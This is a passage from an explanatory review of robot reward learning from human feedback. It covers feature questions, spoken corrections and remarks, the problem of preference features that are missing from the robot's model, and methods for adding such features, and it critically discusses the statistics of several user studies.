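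In the user study, 36 people recruited online were split into three groups of 12, and each person answered 30 questions about mushrooms. One group made only overall comparisons, another also compared the mushrooms on every feature, and the third also described the important features. Everyone learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a reward function that the researchers supplied. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

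| Compared with overall comparisons only | Comparing every feature | Describing the important features |
|---|---|---|
| More difficult | Yes (p = 0.02) | Not significantly (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | Not significantly (p = 0.19) |
| Slower | Yes (p = 0.03) | Not significantly (p = 0.41) |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. With 12 people per group, a test like this would miss a difference of a full standard deviation about a quarter of the time, and smaller differences more often. The paper also says that the third group both described and compared features. If they compared all six, they did everything the second group did and more, yet took no longer than people who neither described nor compared features. They may have compared only the features they had mentioned, or the group may have happened to contain faster people.

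The result for comparing every feature is more convincing, because one would expect it when each pair requires seven answers. It also suggests that students' favourable ratings of feature questions in 2018 might not carry over to a form that asks about every feature.

### When silence misleads

People sometimes leave out features they care about. If two cars kept the same distance from traffic, a passenger who cares a great deal about distance has no reason to mention it. The cautious version of the swap still works in this case, because exchanging two equal values changes nothing. With the bolder version, the robot would wrongly learn that distance never matters to the passenger.

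A passenger may also mention only the main reason. Suppose speed contributes 0.5 to the preference for trajectory A, and each of the other six driving features contributes 0.1 in the same direction. If the passenger says only "speed", the learner creates 63 new pairs, and only the pair with all six other features swapped has the wrong answer. But if the other features contribute 0.4 each, 22 of the 63 are wrong. Swapping therefore causes few errors when the passenger omits a few minor reasons, but many when the omitted reasons were nearly as important as the one given.

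People don't mention some features because they don't notice them. In Lyu and colleagues' study of robot videos, most people overlooked power usage. Other features may seem too obvious to mention, so a passenger who likes the faster of two cars probably won't add that it also stayed on the road.

Hwang and colleagues' experiments with cubes show how useful the inference is and when to soften it. Their method works without a list of features. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a neural network places each trajectory in the same space. The method then splits a trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. The first part has to explain the person's choice, while the remainder should be equal for both trajectories. This second requirement corresponds to the swap because it treats everything the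 person didn't mention as irrelevant to the choice.

Most of the benefit came from that requirement. When the researchers trained on two tasks and then swapped the cubes' colours, average accuracy was 87% with it and 73% without. They also adapted Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons to this setting, leaving out the swaps. On the picking task, this version predicted 62% of preferences correctly, compared with 60% without any reasons and 82% for the full method.

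A softer version lets the remainders differ, as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the choice. It did worse than the strict version with the cubes, where size was always the only reason. It did better in a test where the simulated person gave various reasons and the background colour was misleading, scoring 79% against the strict version's 71% on one task and 90% against 76% on another. The softer version works better when several features contribute to a choice, but not when one feature decides it.

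Leaving a feature unmentioned means something different when a person is correcting a robot than when they are explaining a choice. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who steers a car away from a construction zone and says "Stay away from the cones!" The steering alone is ambiguous because it also changes the car's lane position and its distance from a puddle. A language model identifies the features the remark concerns, proposes how their weights should change, and rates its confidence in each change.

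The system then lets the weights on those features change freely and keeps the others close to their current values, on the assumption that the person was content with them. If a passenger has already taught the car something, this is a safer default than setting the weights of unmentioned features to zero. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the combination reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from the physical corrections alone.

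### Remarks about a single trajectory

A remark such as "move slower" gives both a feature and a direction, whereas a feature answer gives only the feature. Seven features and two directions make 14 possible remarks, as many as the possible answers to a rich query, but the passenger has to watch one trajectory instead of two.

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a robot that learns from such remarks. Before working with a user, the robot trains on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a language model turns each sentence $l$ into a list $\psi_l$ of the same length. Training adjusts these lists until the vector from the first trajectory's $\phi$ to the second's points in the same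 direction as $\psi_l$. Adding $\psi_l$ for "move slower" to a trajectory's $\phi$ then gives the $\phi$ of an imaginary trajectory that is similar but slower.

When a user watches a trajectory and makes a remark, the robot learns from two kinds of comparison:

- The user prefers the imaginary trajectory $\phi + \psi_l$ to the one they saw.
- The user also prefers it to the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, $\phi + \psi_{l'}$.

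The second comparison is between the improvement the user asked for and the others they could have asked for. Like the feature question, it provides evidence about which feature matters most. In simulation, the robot learned better from both comparisons together than from either alone.

If the reward were linear in $\phi$, the trajectory would cancel out of the first comparison, so "move slower" would always count as a general preference for slowness, however fast the arm had been moving. A neural-network reward can avoid this by learning a preferred speed, but it needs more data.

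The robot can also choose which trajectory to show. It picks the one for which it expects the user's remark to give the most information about the reward, as with information gain for comparisons. Because people can say anything, the robot can't list every possible remark, so it uses a sample of plausible ones. It assumes that a remark is more likely the better it matches the change from the trajectory shown to the user's ideal one.

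Hirota and colleagues simulated users of two robot arms, one lifting a cube and the other pressing a button. The robots learned faster from remarks than from comparisons, and faster still when they chose the trajectories themselves. But the comparisons used random pairs of trajectories, so the simulations don't show whether the robots would also learn faster from remarks than from comparisons chosen by information gain.

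They then asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. Each person typed 20 remarks and answered 20 comparisons, in varying order, and rated the robot's best trajectory after every five. Over the whole session, the ratings were significantly higher with remarks than with comparisons (p < 0.05).

| Number of people who found it | Remarks | Comparisons |
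|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison on average, even with typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to choose between nearly equal ones. The time per remark also varied more, since some people wrote long sentences. Speaking remarks would probably be quicker than typing them. More people still found comparisons convenient, so the shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that remarks took less effort.

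In another study with ten people, trajectories chosen by the robot got slightly better ratings than random ones, but the difference was not significant (p < 0.33). Each user saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so the two selections must have overlapped heavily.

The time per remark also doesn't include preparation. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and used 496 sentences, which they generated from three hand-written features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. The robot doesn't use this list when it learns from a user, but it can interpret only the kinds of difference and the objects in its training data. Each remark also concerns a single feature, so the robot would have difficulty interpreting "Be careful around that stove", where "careful" might mean slower, further away or both.

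### When the deciding feature is missing

All these methods assume that the robot can already represent the feature behind a choice, and that its name means the same thing to people as it does in the robot's model. If a passenger cares only about smooth braking, which is not among the car's seven features, the effect of the passenger's answers on the belief depends on which pairs the car shows.

Suppose the smoother trajectory is slower in eight of ten pairs and faster in the other two. The speeds always differ by 1, and the other listed features are equal. The car considers two candidates, with weights of 0.8 and −0.8 on speed, and uses a rationality coefficient of 1. Each choice of the slower trajectory favours the second candidate by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2, and each choice of the faster one favours the first by the same factor. If the passenger chooses the smoother trajectory all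 ten times, the odds are about 120 to 1 that they dislike speed. In fact they don't care about speed, and a needlessly slow car on a clear road would annoy them.

A feature question could make this worse. A passenger who can't find "smoothness" on the list may choose "speed" as the closest option, and the car would treat that answer as independent confirmation that speed mattered.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot estimate the rationality coefficient along with the weights. With a fixed coefficient, the robot can only infer which candidate best explains the person's behavior. If it also estimates the coefficient, a low value under every candidate is a sign that none explains the behavior well. For this to work, the weight vectors must all have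 the same magnitude.

In one example, a robot arm carries a cup and has three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot gave high probability to the right weights and to a high coefficient. A real person's noisier demonstration led to the same weights with a lower coefficient. The third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's features. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest coefficients. A robot with such a belief can ignore the input or ask what the person meant.

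This would not help the car in the braking example. The coefficient that best fits eight slower choices out of ten is about 1.7, so the car would infer that the passenger dislikes speed and answers fairly reliably. The answers would look random, and the estimate would fall to zero, only if smoothness were unrelated to speed in the pairs. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise, especially when the robot has many features to explain the input with, and that only more varied input will reveal it.

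Pairs of trajectories that match on every listed feature would quickly expose a missing one. The car's model predicts that either choice is equally likely on such a pair, so a passenger who chooses the same way every time must care about something unlisted. Information gain scores these pairs at zero, just as it does identical trajectories, so a car that uses it to select questions would avoid the ones most likely to reveal the missing feature. A simpler check would be to add "something else" to the list of features. An "I don't know" answer is less useful because it could also mean that several listed features were tied.

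### Adding the missing feature

One remedy is to learn the extra feature from the comparisons. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used four hand-written features for a simulated car and a fifth that a small neural network computed from the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance to another car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons to train the network and another 75 to test it. The fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the drivers, by 2 to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features already predicted best.

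The extra feature also made the learned driving more personal. With four features, the best trajectories were nearly identical for almost all the drivers, but with five they varied. The fifth feature can't be described in one word, though. For one driver, it combined heading straight, keeping clear of the other car, staying on the road and being to the left of the other car.

Because the feature has no name, the car can't offer it as an answer to a feature question. The feature also overlaps with the named ones, so when a passenger says "distance", part of what they mean may now belong to the unnamed feature. The network can use only the information it receives. Without input about acceleration, for instance, it could not learn that a passenger likes gentle braking.

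In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have the person teach the feature separately by guiding the robot. To teach "distance from the laptop", someone places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature gets steadily weaker along this path, called a *feature trace*. Each point should therefore score higher than every later one, so a trace with 31 points gives 465 comparisons. The robot fits a neural network to these comparisons with the same formula used for noisy choices between trajectories. When its estimated rationality coefficient falls too low, the robot can ask for traces, then return to the input it couldn't explain and update the weights.

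Four traces from an expert on a real arm were enough to teach simple features such as the distance from a table. A feature that involved passing between two objects needed many more. Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Their features were less accurate than expert-taught ones but far better than untrained ones. Adding one novice-taught feature to two known features gave a more accurate reward than learning from expert demonstrations without the new feature. Using only novice-taught features gave no reliable advantage.

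All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to show something as abstract as comfort. Smooth braking would also be difficult, because the method learns features of a single state, such as a position, and braking is a change over time.

A guided motion can also leave it unclear which object the robot should avoid. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could learn from guided motion to avoid the laptop specifically. With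 edits to the scene, one model learned this well and two others marked too wide an area as off limits. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown how easily other people could make them.

Describing a feature in words is a quicker way to add it, and also gives it a name. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and corrects it in ordinary language. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three changes to the list of features. It can add the distance to the laptop and write the code to measure it, widen that feature to cover all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

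The researchers tested the method, FLEX, on seven simulated navigation problems that called for different combinations of these changes. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99.

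Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant (p = 0.006 against adding only, p = 0.031 against removing only). As in the mushroom study, the researchers told participants what to want. They also showed them the goal trajectory, so participants didn't have to work out what they disliked before describing it.

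A car could use such a method to add to the list of features it asks about. If a passenger complained about the braking, the car could add a measure of smoothness, calculate it for every trajectory the passenger had already compared, and apply Bayes' rule to the old answers again. In the braking example, the ten choices that seemed to show a dislike of speed would then be evidence of a preference for smoothness, which explains all ten.

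FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. It also uses remarks only to decide which features to include, so it would not learn from "Stay even further away from the laptop" how much more the distance should count.
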